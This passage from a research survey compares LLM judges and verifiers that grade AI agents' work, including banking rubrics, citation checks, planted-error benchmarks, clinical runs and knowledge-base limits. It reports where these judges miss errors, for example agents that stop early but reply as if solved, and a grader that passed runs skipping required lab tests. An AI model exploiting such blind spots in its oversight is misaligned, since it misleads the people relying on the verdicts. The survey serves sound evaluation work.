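Agent-as-a-Judge could open the files but still made twice as many errors on the banking tasks as Gandalf, and it marked 296 of the 831 unmet criteria as met. Dücker and colleagues point out that its general-purpose file reader can extract formulas and layout only with substantial effort. All four verifiers had trouble tracing a value from one file or sheet to another, with error rates between 14.1% and 28.8%.

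### Verdicts on an abridged record

AutoRubric had the complete transcript, but many systems keep only part of it. They may summarise old steps to save space, or record only the final answer of a helper agent. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured how this affects a judge's verdicts. Using 2,203 test cases from four existing benchmarks, they showed the judge each recorded run in full, in abridged form, and with the missing parts restored. The run and the correct verdict stayed the same. The labels came from the benchmarks, so the study tests how stable verdicts are and adds no new expert opinions.

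The researchers abridged the runs by merging several steps into one, hiding a helper agent's work behind its result, or replacing earlier history with a marker. They looked only at cases where the judge had been right with the full record. Across seven models and four prompting methods, the judges no longer reached the correct verdict in 31.0% of these cases when steps were merged, 30.9% when a helper's work was hidden and 20.3% when earlier history was missing.

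A lost verdict could be a wrong answer or no usable answer, and the balance depended heavily on the instructions. These are the shares of correct verdicts lost when steps were merged:

| Instructions to the judge | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Give a verdict at once | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| List the evidence and decide whether it is enough | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| List the evidence, then audit the first verdict | 9.4% | 39.9% |

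Judges that answered at once lost the fewest verdicts in total but were wrong most often. When evidence is missing, "cannot tell" is usually the better response for a probe because a person can then look at the case, but too many such responses make the probe useless. On one benchmark, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 95.2% of its correct verdicts when it first had to decide whether the evidence was enough, compared with 6.4% when it answered at once.

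The researchers also let judges request missing parts of the record. These judges lost 25.0% of their correct verdicts when steps were merged, so they didn't always request the right parts.

Restoring the full record recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts, but some of that recovery came from just asking again. In a smaller test with two models and two benchmarks, asking again with the same abridged record recovered 22.5% to 33.1%. Restoring only the names of the actions and tools recovered 34.0% to 53.9%, and restoring everything recovered 73.6% to 82.5%. An audit trail that lists which tools an agent used, without their results, would therefore omit much of the evidence a later judge needs.

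### The design behind Gandalf

Dücker and colleagues designed Gandalf by first asking what the rubrics require of a verifier. A language model described the skill needed to judge each criterion, and the researchers grouped these descriptions into nine kinds of check. The most common, at 21.2% of the criteria, is recalculating a figure from its inputs. From the nine kinds of check they derived three principles:

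- **The judge chooses its own steps.** Two criteria that look alike may require different files and tools, so a fixed workflow will suit some of them badly.
- **The judge works in the agent's environment.** It has the same files, software and data tools as the agent. It can see a spreadsheet's formulas, which disappear when a program converts the sheet to plain text.
- **The judge receives guidance on the field.** One document covers all 24 tasks and explains banking conventions and how to inspect files, but it contains no answers.

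A judge with this much access could damage the work it is grading. Gandalf therefore starts only after the agent has finished and works on a temporary copy of the files under a separate user account. Its data tools are read-only. For each criterion, it returns a verdict, its reasoning and the evidence it checked.

With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf's F1 was 0.864 and Archipelago's was 0.852. The 95% interval for the difference includes zero, so the two were about equally accurate. Gandalf cost about one-fifth as much, but much of this saving comes from grading about 50 criteria in one session, whereas Archipelago makes a separate call for each criterion. When Gandalf graded only four criteria at a time, a pass cost $71.85, more than with Archipelago. With GPT-5.4, Gandalf was clearly more accurate (0.892 against 0.765) and cost a third as much.

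The same team built the benchmark and the winning verifier, Gandalf, and derived Gandalf's principles from an earlier version of the benchmark's rubrics. That gives Gandalf an advantage on this benchmark over verifiers designed for other tasks. Its lead on the personal tasks is some evidence that the design works elsewhere, but nobody else can check that result without the data.

The tests that removed parts of Gandalf also give little support to two of the principles. F1 was 0.877 with the guidance and the data tools, 0.881 without the guidance, 0.873 without the tools and 0.877 without either. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance. The guidance made the judge stricter, so the judge found more unmet criteria but also rejected more met ones. Dücker and colleagues suggest that the tools made no difference because the agent had already saved the data it looked up, and because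 many criteria state the expected value. For example, one criterion accepts any figure within 5% of $102.1 billion.

The researchers did not test a version of Gandalf that couldn't open the files or choose its own steps, although these abilities are probably its most important ones. The best indirect evidence comes from RewardKit, a similar verifier that another team developed at about the same time. When both used the same model, their F1 scores were indistinguishable for three of four models, and RewardKit cost 24% to 44% less. This suggests that the approach they share matters more than the details of either program.

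### Similar scores, different mistakes

F1 gives equal weight to passing bad work and failing good work, so two verifiers with nearly the same score can behave very differently. The error counts that Dücker and colleagues report make it possible to calculate both rates on the banking tasks:

| Verifier and model | F1 | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.864 | 13.8% | 6.8% |
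| Gandalf, GPT-5.4 | 0.892 | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| Gandalf, GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.849 | 2.7% | 16.3% |
| Archipelago, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.852 | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Archipelago, GPT-5.4 | 0.765 | 8.6% | 24.1% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.702 | 35.6% | 9.7% |

Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-6.1-Sol made no statistically clear difference to Gandalf's F1. But it reduced the number of unmet criteria that Gandalf passed from about 115 to 22, and increased the number of met criteria it rejected from about 111 to 266. An organisation that has a person review every rejected item might prefer GPT-6.1-Sol because it passes so few unmet criteria. If the verdicts are used to rank agents, a model whose two kinds of error are closer to equal in number may be preferable.

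Model choice can also matter more than verifier design. Gandalf's F1 ranged from 0.719 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 0.895 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, although the researchers ran each of these two models only once. Developers therefore need to measure a verifier's error rate again when they change its model.

### The same model with and without tools

Complete verifiers differ in many ways at once, so comparing them does not show which difference matters. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of tools by using the same model as a judge twice, once with only the material it was given and once with tools. Their benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 recorded agent runs, which cover web research, changes to files and databases, and office work through a graphical interface. For the last two groups, the researchers replayed each run to restore the computer to the state the agent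 had left it in, so that the judge could inspect it.

| Judge | F1 without tools | F1 with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, low reasoning effort | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Tools helped most with slide decks, where they raised F1 (on a scale of 0 to 100) by 31 points for GPT-5-mini and 25 for DeepSeek-V3.2. On database tasks they added only 2 and 6 points. A list of clicks and keystrokes shows little about the finished slide, whereas a database command usually specifies exactly what it changes.

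The scores are still low. The benchmark labels successful runs as 1, and if its F1 treats success as the positive class, a judge that passed every run in an evenly balanced set would score 67. A better model can also make up for a lack of tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5-mini with them. Because of cost, Shi and colleagues gave tools to only two models in their main experiment, and both are now old.

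More reasoning didn't reliably help judges that had tools. GPT-5-mini scored 76.0 at medium effort but 73.8 at high effort, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did about equally well with its reasoning mode on or off. Allowing more rounds of tool use helped, and the first few extra rounds produced the largest gains.

The reference verdicts in AJ-Bench vary in quality. People labelled most of the web research, but six language models labelled a smaller part of it by majority vote. On that part, a judge's agreement with the labels partly measures how similar it is to other models. Scripts labelled the file, database and office tasks, and people then checked the labels.

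Tools may not help a judge when all the evidence is already in the text. You et al. compared judges on three benchmarks in which the judge picks the better of two fixed responses, and found that agentic judges had no general advantage. On JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers, the best agentic judge scored 66.7% and the best ordinary judge 67.7%. The judges used different underlying models, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the results from AJ-Bench.

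For a citation probe, this means tools should matter little when the judge already has the right passage, but more when the passage refers to a table elsewhere in the document or when a later version has replaced it.

### When a program can do the checking

Code can answer some questions without a language model. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 tasks across 33 desktop applications, with an average of 6.9 coded checks per task. The checks read the application's data. For example, a check for a reference manager can look in its database to see whether the folder "Vision" is directly inside "Papers".

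The researchers had people judge the agent's work on 120 tasks, then ran the coded checks and an LLM judge on the same work with the same criteria:

| | Agreement with people on whole tasks | Agreement on single criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Coded checks | 113 of 120 (94%) | 97.3% |
| LLM judge | 95 of 120 (79%) | 92.2% |

The gap is wider for whole tasks because the agent must meet every criterion to succeed, so one mistaken verdict can turn a success into a failure. With 120 tasks, the 95% intervals are roughly 88% to 97% for the coded checks and 71% to 86% for the judge.

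The LLM judge based its decisions on the agent's record of actions and on screenshots, and it could ask for more screenshots. In one case, the agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two adjacent spreadsheet cells but typed both words into one. On screen, this looks almost identical to the correct result, but a program that reads the cells can tell them apart immediately. In another case, the decisive evidence was an error message in a terminal window and a missing output file. A screenshot shows only part of a terminal's history and may not show whether a file exists.

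The experiment therefore varies both the judge (a program or a language model) and the evidence it sees (the application's data or screenshots). An LLM judge that could read the cells might have done much better. The result is strong evidence for giving verifiers access to the underlying state, but weaker evidence that code judges better than a model when both have the same access.

Coded checks also have bugs. Wei and colleagues tested checks written by language models on 450 simple tasks, comparing their verdicts with an LLM judge's. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the researchers' procedure traced 76 of these disagreements to the code. In one example, an agent had correctly tagged three photographs, but the check looked for the tags in a database file that no longer held them and marked four of the ten criteria as failed. An automated repair process fixed 68 of the 76 cases. Before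 these repairs, the coded checks agreed with people on 85.2% of the 120 tasks, not far above the LLM judge's 79%.

A bug in code tends to make the same check fail in the same way every time, and a programmer can find the cause and fix it permanently. An LLM judge's mistakes are harder to predict or repair. But the judge exposed the program's bugs by detecting tags on the screen that the program had reported as missing. Using both and investigating their disagreements is more reliable than trusting either alone.

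A coded check requires a criterion that can be stated as a rule about machine-readable data. For example, a program can confirm that a diagram contains two boxes and an arrow, but it may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects the right boxes. Wei and colleagues found 17 tasks with at least one criterion that code could not check and left them out of the benchmark, so the 94% applies only to tasks that suited coded checks.

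Code can check whether a document cited in a research report is in the knowledge base, whether a quotation appears there word for word, or whether a percentage in the report also occurs in the cited passage. But it can't decide whether a passage about one hospital supports a claim about hospitals in general. A sensible probe would use code for the first kind of check and a language model only for questions of meaning, which would also reduce the number of model calls.

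### What agreement with experts can show

The two bankers disagreed on 7.9% of the criteria, or about 195 of them. Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the final labels on 9.2%, a kappa of 0.79, close to the 0.82 between the bankers. The similar kappas make Gandalf look closer to a banker in accuracy than it probably is. If the senior reviewer sided with each banker about half the time and changed little else, each banker's verdicts differed from the final labels on only about 4% of the criteria, less than half of Gandalf's error rate. This comparison favours the bankers, however, because the labels come from their own verdicts.

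Some of Gandalf's errors may also be on criteria that reasonable experts disagree about. Measuring its error rate only on criteria where both bankers agreed from the start would separate clear mistakes from matters of opinion. Human verdicts are least trustworthy where people can't easily see the evidence, so if a coded check and a person disagree about a hidden spreadsheet setting, the coded check may well be right.

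These studies are smaller than their verdict counts suggest. BankerVerifierBench has 2,464 criteria but only 24 tasks, with one agent run per task. If a verifier can't open a workbook, it may get dozens of related criteria wrong at once. Dücker and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole tasks when they calculate confidence intervals, but they can't show how a verifier would perform on other agents' work or in another profession.

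Average agreement also hides rare, serious mistakes. The banking rubrics give more weight to important criteria, but F1 counts a wrong purchase price and a missing axis title equally. Suppose five of the 831 unmet criteria concern errors that could ruin a deal. If Gandalf went from catching all five to missing all five, its F1 would fall only from 0.864 to 0.860. Even catching all five is weak evidence of reliability, because a verifier with that record could still miss up to 45% of such errors in the long run, at 95% confidence.

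## Tests with planted errors

Serious mistakes are rare in ordinary work, so a sample of real reports may contain too few to show whether a judge would catch them. Researchers therefore insert known errors into sound work and check whether the judge detects them. The idea comes from mutation testing, a software engineering technique used since the 1970s, which adds deliberate bugs to a program to check whether its tests detect them.

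Planting an error creates a gold label without an expert having to find the error first, because the researchers already know what is wrong, where it is and what kind of mistake it is. They can also make as many examples as they need, so they can measure separate detection rates for wrong numbers, swapped citations and missing evidence.

But the known answer covers only the planted error. If the original work already contained mistakes, the test will count a false alarm when the judge correctly flags one of them. An edit can also leave traces, such as a clumsy sentence, that make the planted error easier to find than a natural one. And the researchers choose the mix of errors, so the average detection rate may not match the rate for errors that agents make in practice.

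### Why a detection rate needs a control

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested the method on a simulated customer-support desk. A scripted agent handles refund requests correctly, and a program then makes one change to the recorded run, such as issuing the refund without the required eligibility check. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six faults. Besides the share of faulty runs that a judge flags, Mohammadi reports paired discrimination:

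Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, sees only the request and reply | 61% | 33% | +0.16 |
| Same model, sees and checks every step | 86% | 0% | +0.83 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, sees and checks every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

(Δ covers only the 251 faulty runs whose own originals were in the set, so it differs from a simple subtraction of the two columns.)

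The smallest model has the best detection rate, but only because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Four of the six faults never affect the reply, so the judge that saw only the request and reply received the same text for the faulty run and its original. Its detection rates for these four faults still ranged from 34% to 76%, but it flagged just as many of the matching clean runs, so its Δ was zero on all four.

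Mohammadi's results also suggest that detection rates for planted errors may well overstate how often judges catch real ones. When a language model ran the support desk itself in 60 cases, a rule checker found 13 faulty runs, in all of which the agent stopped too early. The judge that checked every step caught 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. The seven it missed all ended with a reply that sounded like a solution, which none of the planted errors did. However, thirteen runs are few, and both models are small and old.

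Results can also depend on the exact wording of a planted error. One of the six faults adds one of four sentences to the agent's reply, each making an invented promise. The step-checking judge caught one of these sentences all 8 times it appeared and the other three only once in 42 runs.

### 624 citations from one report

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave judges almost the same task as NIST's faithfulness probe. For their Deep-Research Citation Benchmark, they generated one long report on 25 unrelated topics, from calculus to beekeeping, with a web source for each claim. They then altered about 60% of the claims, using 19 types of edit. Some edits changed a date, number, name or place. Others changed the meaning, for example by reversing cause and effect, exaggerating a result or overgeneralizing a specific finding. A few broke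 the link between claim and source, for instance by citing a real page about a different subject. A program from *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), an audit of research agents, divided the report into 624 claim-citation pairs.

The judge receives one claim and the text of the cited page. In separate calls, it assesses source relevance (whether the page covers the same subject as the claim) and factual support (whether the specific facts in the claim appear on the page). It gives a pass or fail for each, with a reason.

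One edited claim describes a Taylor series as a finite sum of terms used to approximate functions near a point, and cites an OpenStax calculus textbook. The textbook covers Taylor series, so the source is relevant. But it defines them as infinite sums, so the claim fails on factual support.

To create the gold labels, six models judged every pair on both questions, which produced 1,248 decisions. A person reviewed all of them and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed. According to the final labels, 79.3% of the sources were relevant, but only 18.4% of the claims had factual support.

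The planted errors can't explain such a low rate of support. If the edits affected about 60% of the pairs, about 250 pairs were unedited, but only 115 pairs in the whole benchmark had support. At least 135 unedited claims therefore lacked support too. (Leung and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that most claims were unedited, which would make this number larger.) These claims had no known answer in advance, so their labels depend on the judgement of the six models and one reviewer.

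Leung and colleagues tested eight judges. They compute F1 with "pass" as the class to find, the opposite of the choice Dücker and colleagues made for the banking tasks. Together with the pass rates, their F1 and kappa values are enough to calculate how often each judge accepted unsupported claims and rejected supported ones:

| Judge | Cost (cheapest = 1) | Relevance: F1 (kappa) | Support: F1 (kappa) | Support: false acceptance rate | Support: false rejection rate |
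|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 (0.523) | 0.649 (0.590) | 2.4% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 (0.461) | 0.724 (0.653) | 9.6% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 (0.636) | 0.710 (0.649) | 4.9% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 (0.542) | 0.671 (0.580) | 13.9% | 18.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.746 (0.343) | 0.708 (0.632) | 10.4% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 (0.463) | 0.670 (0.615) | 2.0% | 45.2% |
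| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 (0.322) | 0.726 (0.675) | 2.6% | 36.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 (0.551) | 0.750 (0.701) | 2.9% | 32.2% |

The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but more expensive judges didn't reliably give better verdicts. For factual support, the confidence intervals of all eight F1 scores overlap. The error rates differ much more. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro have practically the same F1, but GPT-5.4-mini accepted seven times as many unsupported claims, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected two and a half times as many supported ones.

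The judges caught most of the planted errors. On average they rejected about 86% of claims with the subtlest edits, such as a wrong attribution or a mixture of true and false details, and nearly 100% of claims that the researchers had negated. Their main weakness was that they also rejected 18% to 47% of good citations. These rates come from only 115 supported claims, so the 95% intervals are wide, roughly 12% to 26% for the lowest rate and 38% to 56% for the highest.

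The judge's instructions may have contributed to the false rejections. Under them, a claim fails if its facts are contradicted, missing or unverifiable, so a strict judge could reject a claim that follows from the page but isn't stated there. NIST's faithfulness rubric explicitly allows claims that a source clearly implies, so a judge using it could have different error rates.

Suppose a report has 80 good citations and 20 bad ones. At these error rates, Claude Opus 4.6 would reject about 19 of the bad citations but also about 26 good ones, so most of its rejections would be wrong. GPT-5.4-mini would reject about 17 bad citations and 15 good ones. If the error rates are known, a statistical correction can improve the estimate of how many citations are bad, but someone still has to read the rejected citations to find out which ones are.

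### When two rubrics overlap

For relevance, kappa is a more useful measure than F1 here, because a judge that passed every source would get a kappa of 0 but an F1 of 0.885, better than six of the eight judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest kappa because it was far too strict. It accepted only 1 of 129 irrelevant sources but rejected 228 of 495 relevant ones.

The relevance prompt is part of the problem because it covers both whether the page is on the same topic and whether it provides "supporting information for the claims", which the other question is meant to test. In the Taylor series example, a judge could reasonably fail the textbook on relevance because it contradicts the claim. Leung and colleagues found that this was the most common reason for disagreement about relevance, which accounted for 263 of the 378 disputed decisions. NIST's overlapping rubrics could cause the same kind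 of disagreement.

Two of the eight judges, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the six models that helped create the labels. GPT-5-mini had the best F1 for relevance and Opus 4.6 the best for support, but both had an advantage because, on the 870 unanimous decisions, each had already produced the verdict that became the gold label.

Leung and colleagues argue that the overlap doesn't explain their findings about cost and quality, partly because a person decided the disputed cases. On those cases, GPT-5-mini still had the best F1 for relevance (0.832), but Opus 4.6 fell to 0.672 for support, behind GPT-5.4-mini at 0.780. The evidence is therefore stronger that a cheap model can judge relevance well than that Opus 4.6 is the best judge of support.

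The benchmark consists of a single report, and Leung and colleagues used only one set of prompts. The benchmark also doesn't test NIST's idea of completeness, because none of the 19 edits only removes an important qualification from an accurate sentence. Judges may be much worse at catching such omissions. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) cites a study by Fox and colleagues in which judges of machine-written clinical notes detected added or altered content but were close to chance on omissions.

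### Clean and corrupted versions of whole reports

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on much larger pieces of work. Its benchmark, REFLECT, has 472 pairs, each with a clean version and a corrupted one. The error is in the agent's reasoning in 140 pairs, its use of tools in 132, and its final report in 200.

A language model made the edits, which cover 17 types of error. Two annotators then checked that each corrupted version contained the intended error, that the original didn't, and that the edit had caused no other major problem. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.86. Many of the edits are very small:

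- A report on asset allocation has citation numbers 6 and 7 swapped between two neighbouring sentences.
- A report on crop nutrition names selenite, a different selenium compound, instead of selenate.
- An agent looking for results on dark matter searches again for an experiment it has already covered, instead of moving on to another one.
- A sentence about differential equations has "admit" where the grammar requires "admits".

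In the main test, the judge scores each version separately. With a rubric, the score is the average of several ratings, such as coherence and factual accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge succeeds only if the clean version gets a higher score, so a tie counts as a failure.

GPT-OSS-120B was the best judge on the reasoning pairs, succeeding on 45.7% of them. GPT-5.3-Codex was the best on the tool-use pairs (54.5%) and the report pairs (47.5%), but on reports it led GPT-OSS-120B by only one percentage point, or two pairs.

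Because REFLECT counts ties as errors, these results can't be compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. A judge that gives both versions 4 out of 5 every time would score 0%. Qwen3-32B did score 0% on the 140 reasoning pairs, almost certainly because of ties, since the alternative is that it preferred the corrupted version every time. A hypothetical judge might score the clean version higher in 46% of pairs, the corrupted version higher in 14%, and both equally in 40%. REFLECT would give it an accuracy of 46%, although it was right in more than three-quarters of the pairs where the scores differed.

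Equal scores don't prove that the judge missed the error. It might detect a wrong verb ending, for example, and reasonably give a long report the same rating anyway. Equal scores are still a problem because the user can't tell from them that the report contains an error.

Errors involving evidence were among the hardest to detect. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 10 of the 11 pairs where the agent chose the wrong tool, but on only 37.0% of the pairs where the agent credited a claim to the wrong source or stated a fact that no retrieved source contained. The best judge on those errors, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 51.9%. In final reports, no judge did better than 51.8% on the error group that includes wrong citations, missing evidence and invented facts. A judge can't detect swapped citation numbers unless it is given the contents of both sources, so some of these failures may be due to lack of access to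 the sources instead of poor judgement.

### Scoring smaller pieces

Wang and colleagues also had four judges score only the step or passage that contained the edit, instead of the complete record or report. For a reasoning step, the judge saw the steps before it as context. These are the results for three of the judges, all with rubrics:

| Judge | Reasoning: whole record | Reasoning: one step | Report: whole | Report: one passage |
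|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 39.5% | 45.5% |

An error affects the score more when less sound material surrounds it. But some errors are easier to detect with the full context, such as a passage that drifts away from the user's question or a reflection step that doesn't lead the agent to change its plan.

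Rubrics helped all four judges on reports. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they raised accuracy on single passages from 23.2% to 56.9%. Their effect on reasoning steps was mixed, and Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 34.3% to 21.4%. Some of the benefit may come from having fewer ties, because an average of four ratings from 1 to 5 can take 17 values, while a single rating from 1 to 10 can take only ten. Asking the judge to write down its reasoning first mostly helped stronger judges on final reports.

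Judges were most accurate when they compared the clean and corrupted versions side by side and explained their reasoning, but this also cost the most. An ordinary citation probe can't make this comparison because it has no clean version of the report. Some systems, however, do generate several reports and keep the highest-scoring one. When judges had to pick the clean version from among four to seven corrupted ones, their accuracy fell further, especially for research records.

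### Why the two benchmarks seem to disagree

In the citation benchmark, judges rejected 86% or more of the planted errors, but no judge in REFLECT's main test reached 55%. Better models aren't the explanation, because four of the judges were in both studies:

| Judge | Citation benchmark: unsupported claims rejected | Citation benchmark: supported claims rejected | REFLECT: success on evidence errors in reports |
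|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.6% | 47.0% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0% | 45.2% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.1% | 33.0% | 44.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.6% | 20.0% | 31.3% |

Leung and colleagues gave the judge a single claim and the page that should support it, while Wang and colleagues gave it a whole report or research record in which an edit might have changed one word. The questions also differed. Asking whether particular facts appear on a page directs the judge to the error, but asking for overall ratings doesn't.

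The studies also define success differently. A judge that rejected every citation would detect all the planted errors in the citation benchmark, but a judge that gave everything the same low score would never succeed in REFLECT, which uses the clean version as a control.

Mohammadi's paired discrimination suggests a fairer comparison. On the citation benchmark, the eight judges' rejection rates were 51 to 71 percentage points higher for unsupported claims than for supported ones. That is much closer to the 55% to 57% that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved on single steps and passages in REFLECT. The two measures aren't equivalent, but accounting for false alarms removes most of the apparent conflict.

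Ghafouri tested a combination that neither benchmark covers, in which judges gave a yes-or-no verdict on a complete run. The agents worked for at most eight rounds on a test server with the de-identified health records of 100 patients, and each faulty run contained one planted clinical error, such as a dose ten times too high or an order for the wrong patient. Six open-weight judges, including GPT-OSS-120B, assessed 416 faulty runs, their 193 clean originals and 60 runs with harmless edits. These are the results when the judges had to examine each step:

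| What the judge saw | Δ, final answer unchanged by the error | Δ, final answer changed | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the data returned from the health records | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

With the actual health records, the judges did quite well even though they assessed the whole run at once, so the amount of text is probably not the only reason for the low scores in REFLECT. Ghafouri's runs were short, the errors broke fairly clear rules, and the judges were asked directly about errors.

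The table gives good reason to show a citation probe's judge the original source text and leave out the agent's explanation. Adding the agent's reasoning lowered Δ by 0.18 for clinical values the agent had misreported, which were already the hardest errors to catch and are similar to wrong figures in a research report.

Ghafouri also found that the benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory test. A rule-based checker combined with the LLM judges detected 97% of all planted errors. However, the checker had an advantage because its rules covered many of the things Ghafouri had changed, such as patient identity and dosage.

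The citation benchmark is the best guide to how NIST's faithfulness probe would perform, since it uses one claim, one source and a direct question. Its results suggest that the probe would catch most clear errors but also reject many good citations. The REFLECT results matter more for the probes that NIST plans for whole sections of a report, where a single overall score could easily hide a wrong citation.

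The most recent judges in these studies include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are no longer among the strongest models. No one has published a repeat of the citation benchmark or REFLECT with newer judges. Newer models may have lower error rates, but they can also be stricter, as GPT-6.1-Sol was in the banking tests.

### Claims that match a false or outdated source

All of these tests treat the source or record as correct. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses planted errors that agree with their sources. It has 15 pairs of claims, each with a true version and a false one, and both versions come with a web page that supports them. One false claim is that about 46% of Bitcoin transactions involve illegal activity. The cited page contains that figure, but it comes from a 2019 study, and newer data put the share of illicit cryptocurrency transactions below 1%.

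The researchers gradually replaced the true claims with false ones. A citation check from DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark for research agents, gave scores near 100% throughout, because every claim still matched its source. The factuality score from DREAM, the team's own evaluator, fell almost in proportion to the share of false claims.

DREAM ignores the citation when it checks a claim. It searches the web with neutral queries, such as "current inflation rate" instead of "inflation dropped to 2%", and collects evidence for and against the claim. A language model then decides whether the claim is supported, partly supported, contradicted or unverifiable:

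factuality = (supported + 0.5 × partly supported) ÷ (supported + partly supported + contradicted)

Unverifiable claims don't count in this formula, so a report can contain many of them without losing points.

The 15 pairs are an easy test. They include claims that the Earth is flat, that people use only 10% of their brains and that the Moon landings were staged. A language model could reject these from memory, so the result is weak evidence that DREAM would catch an obscure false claim from a plausible source.

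A second experiment used 20 questions about subjects that change quickly, such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States. For each question, an agent wrote one report with information available in December 2025 and two more with search results cut off at earlier dates:

| Average score out of 100 | December 2025 | January 2025 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM, coverage of key information | 79.4 | 44.8 | 22.3 |
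| DeepResearch Bench, comprehensiveness | 50.0 | 50.0 | 44.8 |
| DeepResearch Bench, insight | 50.5 | 48.8 | 41.7 |

DREAM's agent first researches the question itself, then turns the important facts into yes-or-no checks. For the TikTok question, one check is whether the report gives 23 January 2026 as the current deadline for a sale. DeepResearch Bench checks more generally whether the report explains the deadline, so a report with an old date can pass that check.

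This makes DREAM sensitive to outdated information almost by design, since an older report can't mention events after its cut-off. The checks also depend on how well the agent searches. On two of the 20 questions, the report with the January 2025 cut-off scored higher than the current one.

Ben Avraham and colleagues also planted faulty reasoning, such as circular arguments and unsupported claims about causes, in 10 otherwise fluent reports. DREAM's reasoning score fell by about 40% on average, compared with 9% for DeepResearch Bench, which scored several flawed reports higher than the sound versions. As with the other two experiments, the team that built DREAM designed the test, and the sample is small.

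A probe that uses a fixed collection of documents has the same weakness as the citation check from DeepResearch Bench. If the collection contains the 2019 Bitcoin study and nothing newer, the probe will pass the 46% figure unless someone updates the collection or lets the judge search other sources.

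## How the knowledge base limits the verdict

The false Bitcoin figure passed the citation check because its source supported it. That is one of six possible combinations. A claim can be true or false, and the knowledge base can support it, contradict it or contain nothing on the subject. In the invented examples below, an agent writes about a public library, the knowledge base is the library's visitor handbook, and the judge never misreads anything.

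| Claim | Handbook | Example | What the verdict means |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Supports | The report and the handbook both give the closing time as 6 pm, which is correct. | Pass. The claim is sound and has a source. |
| True | Contradicts | The report gives the new closing time, 8 pm. The handbook still has 6 pm. | Fail, but the error is in the handbook. |
| True | Silent | The report mentions a lift. The library has one, but the handbook doesn't cover lifts. | Not found. The claim needs another source. |
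| False | Supports | The library now closes at 8 pm. The report repeats 6 pm from the old handbook. | Pass, although the claim is wrong. |
| False | Contradicts | The report gives 9 pm. The handbook has 6 pm, which is correct. | Fail. The probe has caught a real error. |
| False | Silent | The report mentions a lift. The library has none, and the handbook doesn't cover lifts. | Not found. The agent may have invented the lift. |

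In both lift examples, the judge receives the same sentence and the same handbook, so it can't tell the true claim from the false one. It also can't tell the two passes apart, or the two fails. A better judge wouldn't help, because the missing evidence lies outside the handbook. How far a pass can be trusted depends on how often the handbook is wrong. If 4% of its opening hours are out of date and an agent copies all of them correctly, every claim passes but 4% are false.

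### Why "not found" needs its own verdict

A probe that can only pass or fail a claim will usually fail claims it can't find in the knowledge base. Suppose a report contains 100 claims, and the knowledge base supports 70, contradicts 5 and doesn't cover the other 25. The probe fails 30 claims. If the 5 contradicted claims are false but 20 of the 25 uncovered ones are true, two-thirds of the failed claims are true. If the probe listed the two groups separately, an editor could correct the 5 immediately and look for sources for the 25.

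Counting claims as errors when the knowledge base doesn't cover them also makes the score depend on the document collection. If someone adds documents that support 15 of these claims, the pass rate rises from 70% to 85% without any change to the report.

When a judge finds a contradiction, it can show the passage, and a reader can check it. A "not found" verdict means only that the search found no answer. The knowledge base may not contain the answer, the search may have missed it, or it may be in a chart that the program discarded.

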